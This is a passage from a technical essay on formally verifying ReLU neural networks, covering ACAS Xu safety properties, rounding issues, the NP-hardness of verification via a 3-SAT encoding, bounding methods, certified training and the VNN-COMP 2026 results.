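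SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. It looks for counterexamples, then tries to prove the property by computing bounds for the whole box, and never splits. It settled 92 of the 186 queries, including 54 of the 139 that are provable, so it failed to prove about 60% of the true properties.

Another benchmark in the competition suggests that the number of neurons is a poor guide to difficulty. Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, takes a network and a property and produces a network that computes the same function but is harder to verify. It changes neurons that are always on or always off into neurons that can switch. The 2026 set included ACAS Xu networks and several image classifiers, some in their original form and others rewritten. PyRAT settled 94 of the 120 queries, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled them all.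 A verifier mainly has to deal with the neurons that can switch inside the box, and even a large network may have few of them.

A verifier is software and can have bugs. On the ACAS Xu queries, three of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no similar test for a claim that none exists unless the tool also produces a proof that another program can check. Ladner and colleagues name such checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. For now, the best evidence for the 139 proofs is that three tools reached the same totals and no tool produced a valid counterexample to any of them.

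### One advisory is not a flight

A proof of these properties covers only a single decision, in which the network receives one snapshot of the two aircraft and returns one advisory. In flight the network does this repeatedly, and the turns it advises affect the next snapshot. A proof that the network never gives the all-clear in a dangerous position therefore doesn't show that its advice will keep the aircraft apart. Showing that would require a model of how both aircraft move and an analysis that follows the network through many consecutive decisions.

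The result also depends on accurate sensors, as the AJPF proofs do, and it covers only the properties that someone wrote down. If an input lies outside the boxes of all ten properties, a network could recommend anything without violating them. VNN-COMP 2026 added 50 new queries under the name "monotonic ACAS Xu". Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of them, but monotonicity usually means that an output must never reverse direction as some input rises. Four tools settled all 50 queries, and all 50 properties were false. The networks aren't necessarily dangerous, because it is unclear how much these properties matter for safety, but the results show how little we can infer from the original ten properties about others.

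### Real numbers and rounded ones

Another, subtler limitation of the proofs is that they may not account for rounding. Bollig defines a neural network as a function on real numbers, and many verification algorithms treat it the same way, but an aircraft's computer uses floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number with a fixed number of digits and rounds after most operations.

Rounding can make a result depend on the order of the steps. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives 1. Different software may add up a neuron's many terms in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different scores on two machines. If the two lowest scores are almost equal, this could change the advisory, and a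 property that holds for the network in exact arithmetic might fail for the one on the aircraft.

The verifier does its own calculations on a computer, so it can make rounding errors too. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

The organisers of VNN-COMP have had to deal with this problem when checking counterexamples. In earlier years they allowed small violations of a property's limits to make up for rounding, but this changes the property being checked. Suppose a network's output always equals its input, and the property is that the output never exceeds 1 when the input is at most 1. The property is true, but if the rules allow the input to exceed its limit by 0.0001, an input of 1.00005 counts as a counterexample. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and the organisers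 would have to accept both answers.

Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to satisfy its limits exactly. The organisers run the input through the network on a fixed version of a standard program and check the scores. If the scores violate the property exactly as written, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If they violate it only when the organisers allow an error of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full marks, but the counterexample doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof.

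Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The fixed program makes the verdict repeatable, but it rounds its output, and another program might give a different verdict in a very close case.

For a real aircraft, one remedy is to prove a slightly stronger property. Suppose engineers can show that rounding never changes any score by more than some amount e. If they then prove that, throughout the box, some other advisory beats "clear of conflict" by more than 2e, rounding can't reverse the result. But they would have to establish e for the software and processor on board, and check it again whenever either changes.

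## A 3-SAT formula written as a neural network: why verification is NP-hard

Reluplex settled most ACAS Xu queries without going through every activation pattern, but nobody has found a complete verifier that avoids exponential growth in running time on every network. There is good reason to doubt that one exists, because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. A verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such puzzle, and computer scientists have looked for a method like that for more than fifty years without finding one.

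### Easy to check, hard to find

A 3-SAT formula consists of yes/no variables and clauses. Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is either a variable or its negation. For example,

(x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x3) ∧ (¬x1 ∨ x2 ∨ x4)

has two clauses, where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The question is whether some setting of the variables makes every clause true. Here it is enough to make x1 and x2 true. But a formula with 100 variables has 2^100 settings, about 1.3 × 10^30, and perhaps none of them works.

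Given a setting that works, a computer can confirm it almost instantly. NP is the class of yes/no problems where every yes answer has a certificate, such as this setting, that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

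A problem is NP-hard if a computer can translate every problem in NP into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so translating it into another problem in polynomial time shows that the other problem is NP-hard.

The verification problem for a ReLU network is to decide whether some input satisfies a given set of linear inequalities and produces an output that satisfies a second set. In the ACAS Xu example, the input inequalities described the box and the output inequalities required "clear of conflict" to have the lowest score. If such an input exists, the network violates the safety property.

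Finding a violation is in NP, as explained below. Proving safety is the same problem with yes and no swapped, which puts it in coNP. Every no answer then has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, but a yes answer may not. If every safe network had a short, easily checked proof of its safety, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most researchers also doubt. Many of the checkable proofs that VNN-COMP's organisers would like to require could therefore be short enough to be useful, but some would probably have to be very long.

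### From a formula to a network

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that the negation of x2 is 1 − x2. The clause (x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x3) becomes

c = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − (1 − x2) − x3)

If all three literals are false, the ReLU receives 1 and the clause value c is 0. If at least one is true, the ReLU receives zero or less and c is 1. Each clause needs one neuron, and the output layer adds the clause values. With m clauses, the sum equals m exactly when every clause is true.

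This would be a complete translation if the inputs could only be 0 or 1. But they are real numbers, and while linear inequalities can keep an input between 0 and 1, they can't exclude the values in between. Suppose every variable is 0.5. Then every literal is also 0.5, negated or not, and every clause has the value

1 − ReLU(1 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5) = 1 − ReLU(−0.5) = 1

So this input satisfies every three-literal clause. For example, the eight clauses that contain x1, x2 and x3 with every possible combination of negations form an unsatisfiable formula, because any true/false setting makes exactly one of them false and gives a sum of 7. With all three inputs at 0.5, the sum is 8. A verifier would correctly report that the network can reach 8, but that result doesn't show whether the formula is satisfiable.

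The network therefore needs a second part that detects fractions. For each variable, it computes

g(x) = x − ReLU(2x − 1)

When x is at most 0.5, the ReLU outputs zero, so g(x) is x. Above 0.5, g(x) is x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x. So g(x) is the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A second output adds up g for all the variables. Since no term is negative, the sum is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1.

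The verifier must now determine whether some input with every variable between 0 and 1 makes the clause sum equal m and the g sum equal 0. Such an input exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

The network is small, with one input per variable and a single hidden layer containing one neuron per clause and two per variable. (One of those two computes the plain x in g as ReLU(x), which equals x when x isn't negative.) A formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses becomes a network with 630 hidden neurons (own calculation), which a computer can write out in a fraction of a second. A verifier that ran in polynomial time on every ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

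### Two gaps in the original proof

Katz and colleagues published an argument of this kind in the Reluplex paper. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found two gaps in the argument but saw no reason to doubt the result.

One gap was in the part that detects fractions. Katz and colleagues had used

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1)

for some very small number ε. They claimed that for inputs between 0 and 1 this stays between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. But with ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both ReLUs receive −0.4 and the result is 0. The test lets through 0.5, the very input that satisfies every clause. In fact, it lets through every input between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with a function that equals −g(x), and Katz and colleagues repaired it in a slightly different way in an extended version of their paper.

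The other gap was in the argument that finding a violation belongs to NP. Membership in NP requires a short certificate, and Katz and colleagues had not shown that one always exists. The obvious certificate is the input that causes the violation, since anyone can check it by running the network. But an input is a list of real numbers, and a real number can have infinitely many digits.

Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern as the certificate instead. Given the pattern, solving a single linear program determines in polynomial time whether any input with that pattern causes a violation. For an ACAS Xu network, the certificate is only 300 bits long. The journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), also closes the original gap. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one with a reasonably small number of digits,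 so if any input causes a violation, a short one does too.

This proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLU neurons. If that number stays below some fixed limit k, a verifier needs to solve at most 2^k linear programs, so verification takes polynomial time however many inputs the network has.

### How simple a hard network can be

One might hope that only peculiar networks are hard to verify. Unfortunately, Sälzer and Lange prove that a single hidden layer and a single output are enough. With the network above, one can get down to one output by subtracting the g sum from the clause sum. The clause sum is never more than m and the g sum is never less than 0, so the difference reaches m only if the clause sum is m and the g sum is 0. (Their own network differs slightly but works the same way.)

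The problem remains NP-hard even if the weights and constants are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value, whatever those two values are. It also remains NP-hard if each ReLU neuron takes input from only one other neuron, as long as the network may also contain neurons that add up their inputs without applying a ReLU. Ordinary network designs allow networks like these.

Restricting the inputs to a tiny region doesn't help either, according to Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*. Instead of 3-SAT, they start from a problem about graphs. Each line between two points of a graph has a positive or negative weight, and the question is whether the points can be split into two groups so that the weights of the lines between the groups add up to more than zero. This problem is NP-complete as well. The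 corresponding network has one input per point, and each line with weight w between points i and j contributes

w × (ReLU(xi − xj) + ReLU(xj − xi)) = w × |xi − xj|

Suppose there are three points, and the weights are 2 for the line 1–2, −1 for 1–3 and −3 for 2–3. Separating point 1 from the others gives a total of 2 − 1 = 1. The matching input is (1, 0, 0), and the network's output for it is also 1. Froese and colleagues show that the output can be positive only if some split has a positive total.

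If we shrink the input to (0.001, 0, 0), the output shrinks to 0.001 but is still positive. So if the network has a positive output anywhere, it has one arbitrarily close to the origin, and changing the constants in the neurons can move the origin's role to any other point. It follows that proving "the output never exceeds t" is coNP-hard for any input region that contains even a tiny ball. (Froese and colleagues describe the case of one hidden layer and one output as open until then, although Sälzer and Lange had already proved something very close to it.)

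Froese and colleagues show that for a network like this one, with one hidden layer of m neurons and d inputs, checking at most 2m^(d−1) directions from the origin is enough. With 50 neurons, that is 12.5 million directions for five inputs and about 4 × 10^15 for ten (own calculations). If d is fixed, this bound is polynomial in m, so the hardness depends on letting the number of inputs grow.

NP-hardness by itself rules out only polynomial time, which leaves room for methods that are slower than that but still much faster than 2^n. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger assumption, also unproven, that the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Froese and colleagues show that, if it holds, the time needed to decide whether a ReLU layer ever gives two different inputs the same output must grow exponentially with the number of neurons and inputs. This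 isn't quite the verification problem, but the result suggests that verification adds more than a few extra powers of n to the running time. Froese and colleagues also cite an earlier result by Weng and others that even approximating the answer in polynomial time is hard for deep networks, so settling for rough answers isn't a general solution.

### A hundred formulas at VNN-COMP

One of the VNN-COMP benchmarks consists of 3-SAT formulas rewritten as networks. Ladner and colleagues credit it to Edoardo Manino, who wanted to test verifiers for bugs. On most benchmarks nobody knows the right answers in advance, but Manino knew them for this one, having generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random formulas. The formulas have 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable. The networks closely follow the construction above, with one neuron per clause and two per variable, so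 the largest possible one has 700 hidden neurons (own calculation).

If a formula is satisfiable, a tool should find an input that satisfies it. If not, the tool should prove that no such input exists. The results from 2026 were:

| Tool | Satisfiable formulas solved (of 50) | Unsatisfiable formulas proved (of 50) | Answers counted as incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright | 50 | 50 | 0 |
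| CORA | 49 | 50 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 50 | 39 | 0 |
| ACT | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| NNV, n2v | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 34 | 31 | 14 |
| nnenum | 28 | 3 | 0 |
| Agate | 0 | 1 | 42 |

NNV and n2v found all 50 satisfying inputs but completed no proofs. This is roughly what one would expect, because a tool can stop once it finds one satisfying input, while a proof has to cover every input. But this isn't a clean comparison of the two tasks, because random formulas with few clauses per variable are nearly always satisfiable and usually easy to satisfy, while unsatisfiable formulas mostly have many clauses per variable.

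PyRAT settled every ACAS Xu query but failed to settle 11 of the unsatisfiable formulas. Some of the networks encoding these formulas have more neurons than the ACAS Xu networks, but they have only one hidden layer instead of six. However, they can have up to 100 inputs, and every part of the network helps encode the formula.

The perfect scores don't conflict with the theorem, because formulas with 100 variables are small. A modern SAT solver would normally solve one in well under a second. The benchmark is good at exposing wrong answers, such as the 14 from SuperSimple, but it doesn't show how the tools would perform on formulas that are hard for SAT solvers.

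### Does the worst case matter in practice?

If P and NP differ, the theorem implies that no complete verifier runs in polynomial time on every network and property. It still allows a fast verifier that sometimes returns "unknown", or a complete one that is usually fast but occasionally takes years.

The theorem also doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify. NP-hardness describes how running time grows over an infinite family of problems. The ACAS Xu benchmark is a fixed set of networks and queries, so the best tools could settle all of them without contradicting the theorem.

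Engineers routinely solve huge SAT problems, so NP-hardness alone does not make verification hopeless. For the circuit with 9,510 latches in the first section, a formula that describes 37 steps needs a copy of every latch for each of 38 moments, which makes 361,380 variables before any simplification (own calculation). This looks far harder than a formula with 100 variables, yet the solver found the bug in 69 seconds. When a partial setting leads to a contradiction, a modern solver identifies which choices caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination, which can eliminate a vast number of other settings at once. This works very well on formulas from industry, although nobody can fully explain why.

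I think this reply rebuts the claim that verification must fail in practice, but it gives little reason to think that trained networks are easy to verify. Engineers design circuits in modules with few connections between them, partly so that people can understand the circuits, but ordinary training does not encourage a network to develop this structure.

The share of queries that a tool settles in a competition is weak evidence of how hard trained networks are to verify in general, because the people who propose the benchmarks choose problems that suit the tools. For instance, the vision-transformer benchmark at VNN-COMP is easier because it deliberately uses small networks, since larger ones are so difficult to verify. Its proposers also made it harder by removing the images for which a standard attack found a counterexample or a basic bounding method gave a proof.

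More convincing evidence would come from training networks of increasing size on the same task and measuring how long a complete verifier takes to check the same property. If the time grew slowly for trained networks but very quickly for networks of the same shape with random weights, training would be producing something that verifiers can exploit. The number of inputs would have to grow too, since keeping it small makes the problem easier whether or not the network is trained.

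To identify that something, researchers would need to find a measurable feature, prove that verification is fast for networks that have it, and show that trained networks usually do. Verification is already easier when few neurons can switch on or off inside the input box, but it isn't clear how often this holds for large networks and useful properties. Another example is the two-level lattice network, which combines linear functions in a fixed arrangement of minimums and maximums. Ladner and colleagues note that dedicated algorithms can verify such networks quickly. However, people design this structure deliberately, and the lattice networks in the VNN-COMP benchmark were random examples, so they aren't evidence about what training produces.

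Even if trained networks turn out to be easy to verify on average, someone with a motive to defeat the verifier could choose a hard network, or use a program like Relusplitter to make an easy one harder.

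## Image classifiers: precise bounds against larger networks

A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels gives a network 3,072 inputs, three for each pixel. That is far too many for the input splitting that works with ACAS Xu's five. The network's correct behaviour is also harder to specify. The rule about close aircraft can be written as a few inequalities, but nobody knows how to write "this is a picture of a cat" as inequalities about pixels.

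Verifiers of image classifiers therefore usually check local robustness, the property that a network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a small distance of a given input. Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph "cat". A typical query lets each colour value rise or fall by up to 2 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale, written 2/255, and checks whether "cat" always keeps the highest score. Even if we count only whole steps, each of the 3,072 values has five settings, which gives 5^3072 images, or about 10^2147 (own calculation).

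To prove the property, a verifier can compute a lower bound on the difference between the "cat" score and each other class's score, such as "dog", over the whole set of images. If all these bounds are positive, the network labels every image in the set "cat". The hard part is computing tight enough bounds in a reasonable time.

### Four ways to bound a network

Abstract interpretation runs a program on a description of a set of values instead of on a single value. For a neural network, the description starts as the set of allowed inputs and passes through one layer at a time. After each layer, it must cover every output the real layer could produce, and it may cover more. A proof may therefore fail only because this over-approximation is too loose.

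A small network shows how much the choice of description matters:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the task is to find an upper bound on y. The true maximum is 2.

**Intervals** record only a lower and an upper limit for each value. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This limit is too high because the first ReLU reaches 2 only if x2 is 1 and the second only if x2 is −1, but intervals don't record that both depend on x2. Computing them takes only about twice the work of running the network once.

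**Zonotopes** keep some of these connections. They store each value as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Here the unknowns are x1 and x2. A ReLU that may be on or off doesn't fit this form, so the method encloses it in a sloping strip and adds a new unknown for the position within the strip. For an input z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1. Adding the strips for the two neurons shows that y lies between x1 and x1 + 2, so it is at most 3. But each neuron now needs a coefficient for every unknown, which means thousands of coefficients for an image.

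**Linear bounds**, the basis of the closely related methods DeepPoly and CROWN, use separate lines above and below each ReLU. If its input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This is the straight line from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. With l = −2 and u = 2, it is z/2 + 1, so

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

This upper bound is no better than the zonotope's, but the lower bound is better. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 never rises above the ReLU, so choosing α = 0 shows that y is never negative. The zonotope's strip has parallel edges, so it shows only that y is at least −1.

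In a deep network, the verifier starts from an expression for the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with its upper or lower line, whichever is safe, until only the inputs are left. It first needs the bounds l and u for each neuron, which usually take another backward calculation per neuron. For seven layers of 250 neurons, this takes on the order of a thousand times as many multiplications as running the network once (own estimate). Graphics cards do this kind of arithmetic very quickly.

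**Branch and bound** splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. If the first neuron in the example is off, y is just the second ReLU, which is at most 2. If the first neuron is on, the linear bound is still 3, so the second neuron needs a split too. If both are on, y = 2x1 ≤ 2, and if only the first is on, y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2. Together, the three cases prove that the exact maximum is 2.

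| Method | Range found for y (true range 0 to 2) | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | Two runs of the network |
| Zonotopes | −1 to 3 | One run with a long list of coefficients per neuron |
| Linear bounds | 0 to 3 | A backward calculation for each neuron |
| Branch and bound | 0 to 2 | Up to 2^k bound calculations for k undecided neurons |

Splitting a neuron turns one problem into two, each still containing all the other undecided neurons. If the bounds stay too loose until every neuron is settled, each additional undecided neuron doubles the work. A machine that bounds 10,000 cases a second would need under two minutes for 20 undecided neurons, but about three and a half years for 40 (own calculation).

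Good bounds prevent most of this, because a verifier can drop a case and all the smaller cases inside it as soon as the bound proves the property. Tighter bounds leave fewer cases to check but take more computation for each, so a method that is slower per case can still finish sooner overall.

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026, is named after two ways of tightening bounds with little computation. It adjusts the slope α of each lower line by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing the slopes in small steps that improve the final bound. It also uses adjustable weights β to account for the conditions created by splitting, such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0. The verifier derives extra inequalities from combinations of neuron states that it has already ruled out, much as a SAT solver learns clauses from contradictions.

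### Why better bounds can't replace splitting

In the small example, no method that treats the two neurons separately can get below 3. Take x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Both ReLUs receive 1 and should output 1, but the upper line allows each of them 1.5. The upper line, together with the conditions that a ReLU's output is at least 0 and at least its input, forms a triangle around the ReLU's graph. This triangle is the tightest convex description of a single neuron. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.)

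Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier, after *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* by Salman and colleagues (2019). Salman's team used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that methods of this kind can give for a range of image classifiers. These bounds only slightly narrowed the gap between the images that verifiers could prove robust and those that attacks failed to break. The gap was therefore due at least partly to the triangle relaxation itself, and not just to how existing tools used it.

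The barrier affects even very simple functions. For Bollig's three-neuron network, which outputs the larger of two inputs, the triangle gives an upper bound of 5.5 when both inputs lie between 1 and 4 (own calculation). It therefore can't prove that the output never exceeds 5, although two linear programs were enough to prove this in the ACAS Xu section. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites a proof by Baader and colleagues that the triangle can't give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers, so rewriting the network wouldn't make the bounds exact.

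Interval analysis is weaker still. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) show that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that interval analysis can't prove.

One way past the barrier is to describe several neurons together. In the small example, a joint description of both ReLUs can include the inequality that their sum is at most 2, which gives the exact answer without a split. But Mao and colleagues prove that this doesn't work in general, even if the method finds the tightest convex description of every whole layer. In one of their examples, the first layer computes

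u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5x2 − 0.5), u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5)

and the rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. With inputs between −1 and 1, the first layer can output (2, 0) or (0, 2), but never (1, 1), and the final result is never below 1. A convex description that includes (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also include the point halfway between them, which is (1, 1). There the final result is 0, so the method can't prove a lower bound above 0. For other networks, the error can be as large as one likes.

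Unlike the NP-hardness result in the previous section, this theorem would hold even if computing the descriptions took no time. It also applies when any fixed number of neighbouring layers are described together. Mao and colleagues find two remedies. One adds only polynomially many neurons, which make the network easier to bound without changing its function. The other splits the inputs into convex pieces, and it needs fewer pieces than a method that treats neurons one at a time. Both are promising, but joint descriptions take much more computation, and the second remedy is still a form of splitting.

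### Training a network to be easy to bound

Developers can change the network instead of improving the verifier. Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the network gives the right answer on each training image. Certified training also computes bounds on the network's scores for the images close to each training image, and adjusts the weights to improve the worst scores those bounds allow. This trains the network to have tight bounds. Intervals are popular for this because they are quick to compute, and training repeats the calculation millions of times.

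However, a network with tight bounds has less freedom to fit the data. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP, a method that balances interval bounds against the results of simulated attacks. CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and α,β-CROWN proves robust. Each network had 10,000 queries, each limited to 1,000 seconds.

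| Network and permitted change | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsolved queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wider network | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wider network | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

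Classifiers trained without regard to robustness have exceeded 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for years, so the loss is large, especially at 8/255.

Even after this training, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of the 60,000 queries. Those runs used about 35 days of computing time (own calculation). The timeout rate was highest for the wider network at 2/255, at 14.33% of queries.

This makes it hard to tell which network is more robust. The wider one has a certified accuracy of 60.28%, but the true figure is 74.61% if all its unsolved images are robust. The same reasoning gives the narrower one a range of 66.04% to 72.62% (own calculations). Kaulen argues that better certified training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the guarantees in a reasonable time, and these figures support his argument.

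### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026 is the broadest recent test of what verifiers can do. Its regular track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 queries. A benchmark entered this track if at least half of the participants voted for it, and the rest went into an extended track.

Each team chose one of three cloud machines that cost the same to rent. Ten of the 13 tools ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and an A10G graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The other three ran on one with 64 virtual processors and no graphics card. Each query had its own time limit, and the limits within a benchmark normally totaled six hours or less.

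A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer cost 150, and "unknown" earned nothing. The organisers then scaled the results so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, which gave a benchmark of 12 queries as much weight as one of 1,080. The results in the regular track were:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 2,344.0 |
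| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 | 1,055.5 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 | 1,000.5 |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 0 | 984.5 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 665.3 |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 | 650.3 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 | 450.8 |
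| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 | 0 |

The winner settled 3,164 queries, or 93.8%. Of the 209 that it left open, 199 came from just six image-classification benchmarks (own calculation).

Some of the wrong answers are more worrying than others, because the count combines false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples, which are much easier to detect. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out. The winner's single error was probably an invalid counterexample too, because no tool produced a valid one for that query, so the organisers would have had no grounds to penalise a claimed proof.

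The penalty is also weaker than it looks, because a benchmark score can't fall below zero. NeuralSAT gave 86 of its 94 wrong answers on one benchmark, which reduced its score there to zero but didn't affect its results on other benchmarks.

Some answers in the "proofs" column are not proofs. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the most extreme ones, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound. The competition still credited it with 115 proofs on ACAS Xu because those answers agreed with other tools' results, so a tool can earn points for a good guess.

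Vibecheck took second place. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software written mostly by an AI system from a person's description of what they want. It combines most of the methods described above with a branch-and-bound solver that they think may be new.

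Vibecheck made no recorded errors, even on SoundnessBench, a benchmark with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss. It found 39 of them and reported no proofs for queries with known counterexamples. Bak had already built verifiers and co-wrote the competition's report, so this impressive result doesn't show what a novice could do with the same coding agent. Independently checkable proofs also matter more if people rely on verifiers whose code they didn't write.

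### How the choice of queries affects the score

The 93.8% partly reflects the choice of benchmarks, so it is not the chance that a verifier can settle a real-world query. Almost a third of the queries came from a single benchmark of small text classifiers with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 neurons. The winner settled all 1,080 of these. Without them, its share falls to 90.9% (own calculation).

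People also choose and filter benchmarks to show differences between tools, since a query that every tool or no tool can solve doesn't help to rank them. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that the basic CROWN method could prove robust. After this filtering, SuperSimple, which relies on bounds without splitting, proved nothing on either benchmark, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139 queries. These results understate how well simple bounds work on these networks, because the filter had removed the images they could prove robust.

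Kaulen's benchmark selects for difficulty even more directly. He took ten queries from each of his six networks: two that α,β-CROWN had solved within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that it hadn't solved at all. In the competition, with an average limit of six minutes per query, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 38 of the 60, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples, but no proofs.

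Other choices, such as using small vision transformers, make the competition easier. Teams also know many of the benchmarks from earlier years and can tune their tools to them, a practice the organisers would like to reduce. The choice of benchmarks can therefore raise or lower the score, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Filtering can also hide errors. The vision-transformer benchmark leaves out images that an attack could make the network misclassify, so a tool that always answered "robust" would rarely be caught. ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, typically in about a second each, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, where some counterexamples remain, ACT settled only 49 of 200. Its perfect result on the transformers could reflect a real advance or a bug, and the transformer benchmark can't show which. Ladner and colleagues themselves warn that this benchmark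 may fail to expose unsound verifiers.

The scores also don't show how much the tools improved in a year. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a contest with the same point system but only 16 regular benchmarks. The organisers hope to add benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

### VGG-16 and the size of the claim

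The largest image classifier in the competition was VGG-16, an older but well-studied network with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. It has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. Across the benchmark's 18 queries, the number of pixels that may change ranges from one to all of them. When only some may change, they are chosen at random.

α,β-CROWN proved all 18, so it covered the whole range. It needed 9 to 26 seconds for each of the first 15 and between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds for each of the last three. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. Ladner and colleagues don't say how far each pixel could move or which queries allowed changes to the whole image. The time limits averaged 20 minutes, so the hardest proofs finished with little time to spare.

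A verifier can probably handle such a large network in ten seconds because changing one pixel affects only a few neurons in the first layer, where each neuron takes input from a small patch of the image. The effect spreads in later layers, but if the change is small, most neurons still can't switch. The result shows that verifiers can run on a network of this size, but 18 queries give little evidence of its robustness on the thousands of images in a normal test set.

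Even a proof for every image in a test set would cover only small regions around those images. At 2/255, the region around one CIFAR-10 image contains at most one in 10^5250 of all possible 32 × 32 images (own calculation). This fraction exaggerates the gap a little, since nearly all possible images are meaningless noise. But a new photograph of a cat will almost certainly lie outside every region checked so far, even if it looks similar to a photograph in the test set.

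A developer could run the verifier again on each new photograph. A proof would show that small changes to the photograph don't alter the network's answer, but not that the answer is right. A network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust, and a better network can be just as robust on a photograph of a dog that it mistakes for a cat. Certified accuracy excludes such errors only because people have labelled the test images.

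Some benchmarks test more natural changes than independent shifts in pixel values. MetaRoom tests whether a classifier still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves or turns slightly. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 queries and proved 93 of them. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre along one axis or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A camera on a moving robot normally shifts far more than that between frames.

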